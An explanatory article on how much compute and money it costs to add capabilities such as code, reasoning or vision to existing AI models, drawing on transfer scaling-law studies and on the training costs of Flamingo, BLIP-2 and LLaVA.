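# Compute scaling and the cost of adding capabilities to existing AI models

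## How a capability is added to an existing model, and how the cost is counted

Developers of large AI models usually add a new capability by changing a model they have already trained, called the base model. Training the base model on trillions of words of text and other data takes months and costs millions of dollars. An addition is any later change that lets the model do something it could not do before, or did badly, such as writing working programs, reading images, using a search engine, handling a document of several hundred pages, or reasoning through a problem step by step.

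*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs, measured in operations, has doubled about every six months since 2010. Adding capabilities to existing models may become cheaper as a result, because a larger base model already holds more of what a new task requires, which should leave developers less to teach it, and because chips improve from year to year. If so, new abilities should arrive faster, and from more developers, than the release schedule of new base models would suggest. This claim is hard to judge without specifying what "cheaper" means, because an addition can become cheaper in one sense and more expensive in another.

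### From pre-training to use

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of general text. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly, towards values that would have made the predictions better.

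All training after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical records or program code. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

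A developer pays for training once, however many people later use the model, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compares the traditional economics of language models to those of software, which has a high upfront cost and a low cost for each additional customer. He points out that this changes once developers improve their models by using more compute on each answer.

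### Module, further training, or a new way of running the model

One way to add a capability is to attach a module, a new part with its own parameters. For example, developers can enable a language model to read images by connecting it to a separate network that turns a picture into numbers, which the language model processes much as it processes tokens. They often freeze the base model, which means they leave its parameters unchanged and train only the new part. Adapters are small modules that work on the same principle but sit inside the base model's layers.

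Another way to add a capability is to train the base model further, by fine-tuning or RL, so that its existing parameters encode the capability. The model stays the same size, and each token takes as much compute to process as before.

Developers can also improve a model's results without changing its parameters. They can write better instructions for it, connect it to a calculator or a web browser, or let it work for longer, for instance by having it produce fifty answers and keeping the best. Such a change takes little or no training compute, but it usually raises the running cost. To compare it with training, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Ord cites work on this trade-off in which ten times as much inference compute on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training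 compute. Users can also adjust inference compute for each task. They can use a thousand times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra on an easy one, whereas making the model larger in pre-training raises the running cost of both.

Developers often combine these methods. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart, which Ord reproduces, of the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose with the compute used for RL, which is a one-off cost, and with the compute the model used on each problem, which is a running cost.

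### The two formulas

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Two approximations cover most of the counting. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in training:

compute for one forward pass ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

compute for training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

In a forward pass, a token goes through the model once, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the factor of 2. Training adds a backward pass, which uses the prediction error to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, derives its factor of 6 this way. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits the formula to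 a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and does not count the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers) in N.

Both formulas can underestimate the cost of adding a capability because they leave out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it. This work grows with the context, which is the text the model is processing. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the missing term for a forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 100 billion parameters. For this model, the term adds about 3% to the cost of a forward pass at a context of 4,000 tokens, which is small enough to ignore, but doubles the cost at 125,000 tokens.

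Another correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few of them. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, counts only the parameters active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token therefore takes roughly as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

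Frozen parameters call for more care, since it is tempting to count only the parameters that change. Suppose that a developer attaches a module of 1 billion parameters to a frozen base of 100 billion. The module is 1% of the whole, but training it costs far more than 1% of what training the whole would cost, because every token still has to pass through the base, as *Hugging Carbon* allows for in its estimates. The backward pass has two halves of about equal cost. In one, the error signal travels back through the layers; in the other, the algorithm computes the change to each parameter. Freezing the base removes only the computing of changes. If the module feeds into the bottom of the base, as an image module typically does, the signal must travel back through all of it, and the cost falls from about 6N per token to about 4N. If the module sits at the output end, the signal never enters the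 base and the cost falls to about 2N. Freezing thus saves between a third and two thirds of the compute. (It saves much more memory, which is a large part of its appeal.)

### Why reinforcement learning costs more per token

In pre-training and fine-tuning the text already exists. In RL the model has to write it first. Every token of every attempt costs a forward pass of 2N before any learning begins, and each token that the algorithm then learns from costs the usual 6N. With one round of learning on each attempt, the total is

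compute for RL ≈ 2 × N × (tokens generated) + 6 × N × (tokens learned from)

If a developer has a 100-billion-parameter model make 16 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates 8 billion tokens. Generating them takes 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on all of them takes 4.8 × 10²¹. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the attempts, training drops to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generation, which is unchanged, accounts for more than half of the total. Generation also uses the chips less efficiently, because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so its share of the chip-hours is larger than its share of the FLOP.

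Producing training data can take far more compute than learning from it. Ord describes the training of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, and for each move a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict the results of this search directly. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so if the network learned from each position once, producing the position would have taken hundreds of times as much compute as learning from it. RL on language models need not involve this kind of search, but it also takes more inference to produce each useful piece of training data when the task is harder and good attempts are rarer.

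### A worked example, and three meanings of "cheaper"

Pre-training a base model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the training formula. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The cost share, which is the one-off compute of the addition divided by the pre-training compute of the base, is therefore 0.01%.

Suppose the developer uses ten times as much compute to train a new base model, divides the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, and keeps the fine-tuning data the same. Parameters and tokens then each grow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

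| | Original base | Base with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 10 trillion | 31.6 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Cost share | 0.01% | 0.0032% |

The addition's compute share has fallen by a factor of about 3.2, but the compute it takes has risen by about the same factor because each of the billion tokens now passes through a larger model. Each later use of the model also takes 3.2 times as much compute for the same reason. Whether the reported figure falls or rises therefore depends on whether it is a share or a FLOP count.

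The weakest sense in which an addition can be "cheaper" is that it costs a smaller share of what the base model cost. In fine-tuning, this share equals the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pre-training tokens, because the parameter count appears in both costs and cancels out. A developer can therefore halve the share by pre-training on twice as much text, without making the capability any easier to add. The share does help show whether a developer that can afford the base model will notice the price of the addition.

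A stricter test is whether bringing a model to a given standard, such as a certain score on a programming benchmark, takes fewer FLOP as base models grow. In the table, the FLOP count can only rise with model size because the example holds the amount of data constant. Experiments are needed to determine whether a larger base model would reach the same standard with less data.

The dollar cost of reaching a fixed result determines who can afford to add a capability. Pilz and colleagues attribute changes in that cost to two factors. The price-performance of hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They report that the price-performance of AI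 chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task about every nine months. Over four years, those trends would reduce the cost by a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms, or 160 together, which is close to the roughly two-hundredfold fall. By this estimate, most of the saving came from better algorithms and did not require a larger model. The cost of adding a capability can fall for the same reason, so a falling cost does not by itself show that scaling was the cause.

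Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, from a performance effect, in which a given sum buys more performance over time. Frontier developers tend to use efficiency gains to improve performance, so their spending on additions can rise every year even as the cost of achieving last year's results falls.

Converting the example's compute into dollars requires the speed of a chip and its rental price. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data; *Hugging Carbon* cites a measurement in which training ran at about 28% of that speed. At 30% of the rated speed, fine-tuning the original base takes about 560 chip-hours and pre-training it takes 5.6 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly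 survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers of compute, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For the same amount of computation, the fine-tuning run would have cost about $940 at the October price and $1,300 at the March price, and the base about $9.4 million and $13 million.

### How scaling could lower the cost

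Growth in compute might make adding capabilities cheaper in three ways. Compute may fall in price, developers may spread the cost of a base model over many additions, and a more capable base model may need less new data.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate is based on chips bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It means that the price of a unit of performance fell by about a third each year, halving every 1.7 years. At that rate, the price of the larger fine-tuning run in the table would fall to that of the smaller one in just under three years.

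Growth varied widely around this average. Price-performance improved by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Epoch AI also uses purchase prices for the chips alone, without the servers around them, and the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so a developer's actual costs can change quite differently.

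Costs have risen for developers who rent chips. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents for AI chips rose by 20% to 70% over a year, while buyers of new hardware were getting more for their money. Demand had exceeded supply. The rise may have ended in November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays the details, reports that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and that an executive at one company said prices in some multi-year contracts had recently fallen by 30% to 40%. Rents depend on scarcity as much as on technology, so a few months of data are weak evidence of the long-run trend.

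The prices users pay for a model's output are also a separate matter. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that these prices moved in the opposite direction to chip rents during 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

Cheaper chips lower the price of pre-training and of adding a capability by the same proportion, so they do not favour additions. They also account for only part of the growth in compute. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months and price-performance doubles every two years, then over two years compute grows sixteenfold and price-performance twofold. Most of the remaining factor of eight has to come from larger budgets.

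The compute used to train the base can be divided among the additions made to it. If a developer makes only one addition to the original base in the table, that addition's share is the whole 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With ten additions, each share is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still a thousand times the compute of the fine-tuning itself. The share falls to the 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP of a fine-tuning run only with ten thousand additions. Sharing the base doesn't reduce the compute needed to make an addition, but it does change who can make one. As Pilz and colleagues observe, a developer that releases a model's parameters lets others avoid the initial investment, and the base costs them nothing to obtain. Ord adds that free parameters are worth less where a capability depends on heavy inference, because whoever downloads them still has to pay the running cost.

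The remaining route, a more capable base that needs less new data, is the only one by which a larger model could itself reduce the compute of an addition. Because a larger model uses more compute per token, a 3.2-fold increase in parameters requires the data needed for a given result to shrink by a factor of more than 3.2 before the addition takes fewer FLOP. If the larger base in the table needed only 500 million tokens to reach the standard that the original reached on 1 billion, fine-tuning it would take 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still more than the original's 6 × 10²⁰. If it needed only 200 million, fine-tuning would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than the original.

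## Programming added to a text model: what larger models save in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how quickly the need for fine-tuning data falls as models grow. They took language models pretrained on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python programs, and compared them with models trained on Python from scratch.

Developers now seldom add programming to a text-only model, as the experiment did, because general pre-training data already include large amounts of code. The largest models in the experiment were also only about a hundredth of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The experiment's lasting contribution is a way to express the value of pre-training as an amount of data, which lets researchers calculate how much data a larger base model saves.

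### Pre-training measured in characters of Python

Hernandez and colleagues trained three groups of models. The first trained only on Python. The second trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then on Python. The third trained on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, such as C, Java and JavaScript, then on Python. The largest model and the largest dataset were each about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They trained every model until its performance stopped improving.

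The measure of performance was the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, on Python files that the models had not seen. The effective data transferred is the additional Python that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to match a fine-tuned model's loss. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The effective data transferred was roughly a thousand times the amount of Python used for fine-tuning.

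When Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding parameters.
- k, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The exponents α and β give the effect of more Python and of a larger model.

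For models that had read only text, k was 1.9 × 10⁴, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 1 million characters of Python, a model of 10 million parameters therefore gets

D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁸ characters

and a model of 100 million parameters gets about 2.5 × 10⁸. Pre-training is worth 100 million characters to the smaller model and 250 million to the larger one. The formula is an average over many runs, and single runs can lie some way off it: for the 40-million-parameter illustration it gives a factor of a little under 500 instead of a thousand.

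Pre-training matters less as Python data becomes more plentiful. For the 100-million-parameter model, pre-training was equivalent to adding 250 times the fine-tuning data when there were 1 million characters of Python, but only 38 times when there were 10 million. On a fixed dataset, models trained only on Python stopped improving with size once the data ran short, while pre-trained models kept improving, though more slowly.

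Transfer also depended on the pretraining data. For models whose pretraining data included code in other languages, k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. For a model with 100 million parameters fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python, the transferred data come to about 8.7 × 10⁸ characters, 3.5 times the figure for pretraining on text alone. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by only 2.4.

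Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself rather than from any Python already mixed into it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-only models performed about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. To test whether hidden Python explained this, they added that much Python to the pre-training data. If it did, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it grew 4.5-fold.

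### Why a larger base takes less compute to fine-tune

Take two text-only bases, one with ten times the parameters of the other, and require that pre-training give both the same amount of transferred data. Setting the two values of D_T equal gives

D_F(large) ÷ D_F(small) = 10^(−0.38 ÷ 0.18) = 10^(−2.1) ≈ 1/130

Hernandez and colleagues round this figure, treating a tenfold increase in model size as equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model ten times larger, trained on 1/130 of the data for the same number of passes, needs 10 × 1/130, or about a thirteenth, of the compute. More generally, compute falls as model size grows whenever β is larger than α, because the reduction in data then outweighs the extra compute per token.

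Transferred data, D_T, is defined by comparing each model with a Python-only model of the same size. Equal D_T at two sizes therefore means equal loss only if Python-only models of both sizes reach the same loss on the same data. This is roughly true when data are scarce, because performance then stops depending on size. If the larger Python-only model does somewhat better, the saving is greater than the calculation suggests.

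The result therefore depends on Python data being scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define the low-data regime as at most 10% of the data a model needs to get within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python. Outside that regime, their formula no longer fitted well. With abundant Python, some small pre-trained models performed worse than models that had not been trained on text, an effect they call ossification.

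The range of the data limits the result too. The fit covers about three orders of magnitude in fine-tuning data, and a hundredfold cut spans two of them. By the formula, the 100-million-parameter model would need only about 7,700 characters to match the smaller model's 1 million, but the smallest dataset in the experiment held 100,000 tokens. The formula is safer to apply to smaller increases in model size. Doubling the model cuts the data needed to less than a quarter and the compute to a little under half.

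The assumption that both models make the same number of passes over their data is also uncertain. In the experiment, larger models generally needed fewer passes, but smaller datasets needed more, and here the larger model trains on the smaller dataset. It would have to make thirteen times as many passes as the smaller model to lose the whole saving. Rules from pre-training offer little guidance because models learn differently when they see the same few examples repeatedly (*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, 2026).

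These results all come from one pair of distributions, English text and Python, with no labelled examples and little tuning of the training settings. For base models whose pretraining included other code, the same algebra gives a 9,000-fold cut in data for a tenfold larger model, which is hard to believe as a forecast. The figure is so large because extra Python hardly increased the transferred data in those models, so in the formula a larger base model can replace nearly all of the Python.

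### How many additions would pay for the larger base

The calculation so far treats the base as already paid for. Suppose instead that a developer must choose between a base of N parameters and one of 10N, pre-trained on the same P tokens, and intends to fine-tune it many times on D_F tokens each. With one pass through the data,

extra pre-training compute = 6 × 9N × P

compute saved per addition = 6 × N × D_F × (1 − 1/13)

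additions needed to break even ≈ 9.8 × P ÷ D_F

Hernandez and colleagues used 24 billion characters of text. If each addition takes 1 million characters on the smaller model, and tokens are about equally long in text and code, the larger base model saves enough compute to offset its extra training compute after about 235,000 additions. If each fine-tuning run makes ten passes over its data, the number is still about 23,500.

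The result is similar for the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter base and a successor with ten times the pre-training compute. The successor has 3.2 times the parameters, so by the formula it needs only one-eleventh of the fine-tuning data. That is well beyond the 3.2-fold reduction needed to offset its higher compute per token, and fine-tuning drops from 6 × 10²⁰ to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But pre-training the successor takes an extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would take about 125,000 additions to recover that. These estimates apply the formula to models far larger than any in the experiment, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

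The cost of data can change whether a larger base saves money overall, because people often have to write or label the data. At the March 2026 rental price, the larger base costs about $117 million more to pre-train and saves about $940 of compute on each addition. If each dataset would otherwise cost $1 million to collect, the larger base also saves about $910,000 of that, so about 130 additions would cover the extra pre-training cost.

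The larger model takes less compute to fine-tune but more to run, and after about a billion tokens of use, the extra compute spent running it cancels the saving. A developer would therefore not build a larger base model to save compute on adding capabilities. The saving matters to a developer that has built the larger model for other reasons or can download one.

### Longer pre-training and the transfer gap

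A developer can also spend more compute on pre-training by training a model of the same size on more text. This makes a capability easier to add only if the extra text contains something useful for the new task.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved at intervals during training. He took 15 checkpoints, from about 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens into pre-training, and fine-tuned each on five kinds of data: recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the energy company Enron, the genome of a house cat, and an encyclopedia of a fictional world, which another language model wrote so that its contents could not have appeared in pre-training. He used ten dataset sizes for each combination, for a total of 750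 training runs.

Barnett fitted the results to a formula for the loss L:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, each of about 2 million tokens, and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. The exponents α and β, which are not the ones in the Python formula, show how quickly pre-training and fine-tuning reduce the loss. As p grows, the term A × p^(−α) shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap, which is the part of the difficulty that more pre-training on the same kind of data cannot remove.

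For the fictional encyclopedia, the fitted values are A = 285, α = 0.73 and G = 2.57. The pre-training term falls from about 5.0 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.05 at the last, after 143,000 steps, when it is about 2% of the bracket and the transfer gap, G, is the rest. For the mathematics papers, the term ends at a similar value, 0.04, but G is only 0.17, so further pre-training can still remove a fifth of the bracket.

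The formula also gives how much less fine-tuning data a longer-trained model would need to reach the same loss. The last column of the table shows the limit of this saving with unlimited further pre-training.

| Fine-tuning data | Pre-training term at the last checkpoint | Transfer gap G | Largest possible saving in fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 0.05 | 2.57 | 14% |
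| Statistics textbook | 0.10 | 1.31 | 46% |
| Enron emails | 0.13 | 0.60 | 71% |
| Mathematics papers | 0.04 | 0.17 | 97% |
| House cat genome | 0.01 | 0.55 | 7% |

Doubling the length of pre-training would save about 6% of the fine-tuning data for the encyclopedia and about three quarters for the mathematics papers. The savings differ mostly because extra fine-tuning data helps much more with the encyclopedia. With 1,000 fine-tuning tokens, doubling pre-training lowers the predicted loss by about 0.01 in both cases, while doubling the fine-tuning data lowers it by 0.09 for the encyclopedia and by less than 0.006 for the mathematics papers. The encyclopedia describes an invented world, so a model can't learn its facts from general text, whereas training on a little more general text easily replaces a few hundred tokens of mathematics.

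These estimates are rough. The largest fine-tuning sets held only 1,100 tokens, a page or two of text, and the 95% confidence interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17. If the gap were zero, there would be no limit to the saving. G is also not simply a measure of how unfamiliar the data are. The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is larger than the mathematics papers' gap. The cat genome has a fairly small gap even though it is not language, which Barnett attributes to its having little structure for a model to learn.

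The encyclopedia result is compatible with the Python result because the two experiments varied different things. Hernandez and colleagues enlarged the model, while Barnett kept its size fixed and lengthened its training. A larger model might have a smaller transfer gap, and some evidence from computer vision supports this. Barnett took his formula from *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* by Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), who pre-trained image networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. They tested networks of 18 to 152 layers on two pairs of tasks and found that the gap shrank roughly as a power of network size.

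Barnett speculates that language models behave the same way, but he did not have the compute to test this. His fitted values imply that for the encyclopedia, where almost only the gap remains, a tenfold larger model would take less compute to fine-tune to the same loss only if its gap were at least a quarter smaller.

### Larger models and labelled data

Many additions use supervised data, examples that pair an input with the desired output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied these with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to translate from English into German and Chinese and to summarise news in several languages, with up to 25 million examples. Their formula is

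L = A × X^(−α) × D_f^(−β) + E

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is either the number of parameters or the amount of pre-training data. The same algebra applies as before: for an equal loss, the data needed fall as X^(−α/β). The table gives the exponents for model size when all parameters are trained, with the Python result for comparison. Its last two columns follow from the exponents, assuming equal passes.

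| Task | Source | Exponent for model size | Exponent for fine-tuning data | Data needed after doubling the model | Fine-tuning compute after doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, from text | Hernandez and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.18 | 23% | 46% |
| English to German | Zhang and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.15 | 9% | 18% |
| English to Chinese | Zhang and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.14 | 19% | 37% |
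| Summarisation | Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.087 | 15% | 30% |

On all four tasks, a larger base model reaches a given loss with less fine-tuning compute, so the Python result was not limited to small models or unlabelled data. More pre-training text also helped, but less. The exponents for pre-training text were 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11, which means that doubling the text cuts the fine-tuning data needed to roughly 40%. Longer pre-training seems to help more here than with Barnett's encyclopedia, but the tasks were also closer to the pre-training text, which for each translation model included billions of tokens in both of its languages. The formula also has no term for a transfer gap, and the amounts of pre-training text differed by a factor of only about 3.4, which is too narrow a range to show whether the benefit levels off.

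The evidence on model size also has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to four model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and checked it on 16-billion-parameter models. Some of the predictions were poor, partly because the English-Chinese model had trained unstably. For translation into German, the most favourable row in the table, loss across model sizes had almost no correlation with a separate score for translation quality. The correlation was −0.18, compared with −0.98 for Chinese, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The large saving for German at equal loss may therefore not be a saving at equal quality.

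Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that leave the base model frozen, such as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's existing ones. With these methods, the quality of the result depended mainly on the base model. Extra fine-tuning data helped much less than when all parameters were trained, and enlarging the added module had almost no effect. The researchers recommend freezing the base and training a small module if a developer has a few thousand examples, and training the whole model if the developer has millions.

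*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the idea of effective data to choose how much data from each field to include in a fine-tuning set. The method counts examples from the other fields as a smaller number of examples in the field of interest, and uses the total to predict the loss.

### Where size helps less

Transfer depends on which data a developer combines. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) tested this across languages in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It measured how training on two languages at once affects the learning of one of them, on a scale where zero means no effect. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a second language usually slowed the learning of the first, especially when the scripts differed.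 The loss from adding languages shrank as models grew, which agrees with the fine-tuning results, although these runs mixed the languages from the start.

Electrocardiogram models are a counterexample. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 20,000 to 200 million parameters on 2.3 million electrocardiograms. They then fitted the Python formula to one family of these models on six new medical tasks. On all six, fine-tuning a pre-trained model took less data than training one from scratch, but the exponent for model size was negative, so pre-training saved larger models less data than smaller ones.

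This means that the calculation for Python cannot be applied to these recordings. The larger models did not necessarily perform worse, since the formula compares each model with an untrained one of the same size. The models had learned from doctors' labels for six conditions, and their performance on that original task depended mainly on the amount of data and less on model size. A larger model may therefore have learned little extra that could help with a new task. The saving was greatest on tasks that resembled the original one, such as reading other adult electrocardiograms.

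## Vision added to language models

Hernandez and colleagues could add Python to a text model just by training it further, because programs are text and a language model already has tokens for them. A text-only model has no way to take in images, which are grids of pixels. Developers can attach a trained vision network to the finished language model, which can take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. They can also continue pre-training on a mixture of text and images, which in one recent case took about as much compute as training the base model.

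### How a picture becomes input for a language model

An attached vision module has two parts. The image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). The projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent its own tokens.

Image encoders usually learn from captions. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) uses an encoder trained with the same kind of objective as CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI. One network processes pictures and a second processes captions. Training makes each picture's vector more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to the vectors of the other captions in the batch, so the encoder learns to represent what captions mention. The developers then discard the caption network.

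For example, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scales a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 squares. The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square. The projector turns each of these into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the width of the language model's token vectors (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model receives the 576 vectors with the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer in the usual way.

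The projector has to learn which token-like vectors will make the language model respond correctly. In the first version of LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix as the projector. At the widths above, such a matrix has 1,024 × 5,120, or about 5 million, parameters. They trained it in two stages:

1. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pictures with captions. The model predicted each caption token by token.
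2. They kept the encoder frozen but trained the language model along with the matrix, in three passes over 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures.

LLaVA's language model is frozen in only one of the two training stages. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training the projection matrix alone was enough for a chat demonstration, although it took longer. Researchers still use the method with small changes. For example, the experiments in *OnceSelect* (2026) combine a frozen CLIP encoder with a two-layer projector, and add LoRA modules to the language model instead of training all of it.

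### What Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA cost to train

DeepMind's Flamingo predates LLaVA and is far more elaborate. A component called a resampler reduces each picture to 64 vectors. New layers inserted between the layers of Chinchilla, a frozen 70-billion-parameter language model, let each text token draw on those vectors. Each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so at the start of training the combined model gives the same output as Chinchilla. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this design as the template for frozen language models with learned visual adapters.

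In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the compute needed to connect an image encoder to a language model. Their connecting module, the Q-Former, has 188 million parameters and passes only 32 vectors per image to the language model. They trained it with the image encoder alone for the first 250,000 steps, about three quarters of the total, and connected the frozen language model only for the last 80,000.

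| | Flamingo (largest version) | BLIP-2 (largest version) | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 70 billion parameters, frozen | 11 billion, frozen | trained in the second stage |
| New parameters | 10.2 billion | 188 million | about 5 million |
| Training data | 2.1 billion image-text pairs, 27 million videos, 43 million web pages | 129 million images | 595,000 pairs, then 158,000 examples |
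| Hardware | 1,536 TPU v4 chips for 15 days | 16 A100 chips for under 9 days | 8 A100 chips |
| Chip-hours | 552,960 | under 3,500 | about 80 (estimate) |
| Cost share (estimate) | 39% | under 2% | 0.04% |

The compute shares are rough estimates that assume each base model was pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens and the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. The share would be half as large for a base model trained on twice as many tokens. The rated speed of Google's TPU v4 is 275 trillion operations a second, according to *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022). The LLaVA figures are calculated from the training formulas for a 13-billion-parameter language model, with examples of 300 tokens in the first stage and 500 in the second.

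Even with large errors in these assumptions, adding vision to Chinchilla to make Flamingo took a lot of compute. Flamingo's training used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model on 390 billion tokens. Freezing Chinchilla could save at most about a third of the compute used in it, because the new layers begin before its first layer. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, freezing the language model cut the time per training step by 28%, from 2.42 to 1.74 seconds. LLaVA took little compute mainly because it was trained on fewer than a million examples.

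Freezing the language model protected what it had already learned. When Alayrac and colleagues trained it along with the new layers in the 3-billion-parameter version, the overall score on picture and video tasks fell from 70.7 to 62.7. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Researchers had the same problem when they fine-tuned the open language model OLMo on images.

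All three training figures exclude the compute used to train the vision encoders. Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo's encoder from scratch on 512 TPU v4 chips, in 1.2 million updates with batches of 16,384 image-text pairs. One day on those chips is 12,288 chip-hours, over three times the total for BLIP-2. The BLIP-2 and LLaVA teams used encoders that others had already trained and released.

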